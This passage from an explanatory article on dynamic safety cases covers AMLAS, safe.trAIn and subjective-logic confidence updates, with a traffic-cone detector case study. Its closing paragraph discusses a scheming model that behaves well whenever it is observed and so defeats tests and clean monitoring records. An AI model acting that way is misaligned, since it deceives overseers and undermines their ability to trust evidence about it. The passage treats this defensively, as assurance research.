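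Hawkins also helped to develop AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine-learning components in autonomous systems. Its earlier stages cover safety requirements, data, training and verification. In the deployment stage, engineers integrate the trained model into the wider system and test the two together. They record the model's erroneous behaviour and have to argue that the system remains safe despite it. That record could feed directly into a hazard log. The stage could also help find faults like Waymo's school-bus problem, which arose when a new prediction method interacted with an older feature. But the tests have to include the situation that triggers the fault, and AMLAS can't guarantee that the engineers will think of it.

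A German rail project, safe.trAIn, comes closer to continuous updating. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) describes how the project's development tools automatically put the latest test evidence into the safety argument. An independent authority assesses each version, concentrating on the most recent changes. This focus saves a lot of repeated work when engineers change ordinary code, but it is riskier after retraining, when the assessors need regression tests across the whole task.

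Cârlan and colleagues adapted dynamic safety cases to frontier AI in 2024. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose linking claims to live measurements in a continuous evaluation pipeline. They also point out that many organisations build products on another company's language model, which the provider may update without notice. The organisation's safety case may then describe an outdated version of the model. An update can trigger re-evaluation only if the organisation knows about it, so contracts with model providers would have to require notice or let customers keep a fixed version.

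### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

An ordinary probability may not show how much evidence is behind it. Someone who has seen one success and one failure may put the chance of success at 50%, and so may someone who has seen a thousand of each. *Subjective logic* distinguishes the two cases by splitting confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) uses it to update a safety case while a system is running.

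For *r* successes and *s* failures, their standard formulas are

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The constant 2 determines how quickly uncertainty falls as results come in. A larger constant would require more evidence for the same reduction. With no evidence, uncertainty is 1. If a monitor has recorded 196 successes and 2 failures, the denominator is 200, so belief is 0.98, disbelief is 0.01 and uncertainty is 0.01.

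Suppose the developer updates the model. The old results came from a different version, but the two versions probably have a lot in common, so discarding all the evidence would be wasteful. If engineers keep a tenth of it, they have the equivalent of 19.6 successes and 0.2 failures, and uncertainty rises to about 0.09. The expected chance of success below assumes that, without evidence, success and failure are equally likely.

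| Old evidence kept | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 98.5% |
| Half | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 98% |
| A tenth | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 94.5% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

If a tenth of the earlier version's evidence is kept, the expected chance of success falls by only four points, but uncertainty is nine times as high. This is a sensible way to represent an untested update, since there is no evidence yet that the new version is worse. The new version needs about 178 results of its own to bring uncertainty back down to 0.01. A company could require that many results before ending an interim restriction.

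The difficulty is choosing how much earlier evidence to keep. Herd and Heinemann suggest giving evidence less weight over time when no new evidence arrives, but they leave the details to future work and give no figure for model updates. The tenth used here is arbitrary. Developers under pressure to release could keep half instead, which would reduce the new testing they need to about 99 results.

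Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by rerunning the old tests on the new version and counting the negative flips. This takes little effort with stored questions or recorded drives, but field data is the hardest evidence to replace because a street encounter with the old version can't be repeated with the new one. The choice of discount therefore matters most for field data.

### What Herd and Heinemann tested

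Herd and Heinemann tried their method on software that detects traffic cones at motorway roadworks. In tests before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. They then ran it in a driving simulator and attached a safety performance indicator to the claim about the detector's performance. A violation occurs whenever the detector misses at least half the nearby cones in a camera frame. The method updates confidence in the claim after every ten frames.

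Frames without a violation raise belief gradually. Violations have a much stronger effect because, after adding the new counts to the old ones, the method also moves part of the belief directly into disbelief. Suppose the claim starts with the 196 successes and 2 failures above, and three of the next ten frames are violations. Adding the counts alone would leave belief at 0.97. The disbelief in the indicator for those ten frames is 3/12, or 0.25. If the method moves that share of belief into disbelief, belief in the claim drops to about 0.73.

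This is intentional, because Herd and Heinemann want a violation to prompt action quickly, even if the result departs from ordinary probability theory. In their simulations, belief fell when the detector missed cones and then recovered slowly. It rose steadily in a run without violations, and considerable uncertainty remained after a short night-time run. The method therefore behaved as designed, but they haven't shown that it predicts accidents or helps safety staff make better decisions.

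The method would be harder to apply outside a simulator. The simulator has the position of every cone, so it can identify those the detector misses, but a car on the road usually can't. The method also assumes that each group of frames is independent. A camera taking ten frames a second records 196 frames in about 20 seconds, and if they all show the same row of cones, they are closer to one observation than to 196. Confidence could become very high before the car had passed a single set of roadworks. Herd and Heinemann plan to address this correlation in later work.

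Their starting numbers are also easy to misread. The detector's 95.7% success rate becomes a belief of 0.96 in the claim about its performance, with some uncertainty added for doubts about the dataset. But if the safety requirement were 99%, the same test results would be strong evidence that the detector doesn't meet it. The formulas are safer to use when each count records whether a stated requirement was met, as in the running indicator.

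A monitor can check a model's inputs without knowing the right answer. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) simulates a line of automated vehicles that read speed-limit signs. Software compares each image with the training data, and if the image looks too different, the vehicle stops using its reading of the sign and switches to a simpler form of cruise control. This would help with a change in the inputs, like the hospital's new scanners. It can't catch a model that misreads an ordinary sign, and it may flag an unusual image that the model reads correctly.

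### Hazards missing from the argument

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) shows how to carry belief, disbelief and uncertainty through a whole safety case. When a conclusion requires several independent claims all to be true, the method in effect multiplies their probabilities. Like any method that puts numbers on claims, it can assess only the claims that somebody has written down.

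Suppose a safety case lists ten hazards, and the expected probability that engineers have controlled each one is 98%. The probability that they have controlled all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If they had overlooked one of the hazards, the calculation would have given 83%. A less thorough case therefore scores higher, and a company's calculated confidence falls when it discovers a new hazard and adds it to the log.

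Herd and colleagues offer a partial answer, because their method can represent assumptions explicitly. Engineers could add the assumption that they have found every important hazard and give it a high uncertainty, which would lower the top-level confidence to a more realistic level. They would have to set that uncertainty by judgement, because there are no successes and failures to count for this assumption. A record of how often field data reveal new hazards would at least inform that judgement. If staff have found a new hazard every month for a year, they have little reason to believe the list is complete.

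Diemert is also wary of false precision. His alternative lets assessors express belief in phrases such as "very high" and provides formal rules for combining them. This makes it clearer that the inputs are judgements, but it doesn't reveal missing hazards either. People still have to look for those, as the DeepMind reviewers did with their counter-cases.

Scheming is harder still because the system may influence the evidence. Barrett and colleagues warn that a model with enough stealth would defeat the tests meant to detect stealth. In the subjective-logic method, every period without a violation increases belief in the claim. That is reasonable for a cone detector, which cannot behave better when someone is checking. But if a scheming model behaved well whenever it was observed, a clean record would be equally likely whether or not the claim was true, so it should not raise confidence. A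 developer would need evidence that depends less on the model's cooperation, such as strict limits on what it can access or an examination of its internal workings.
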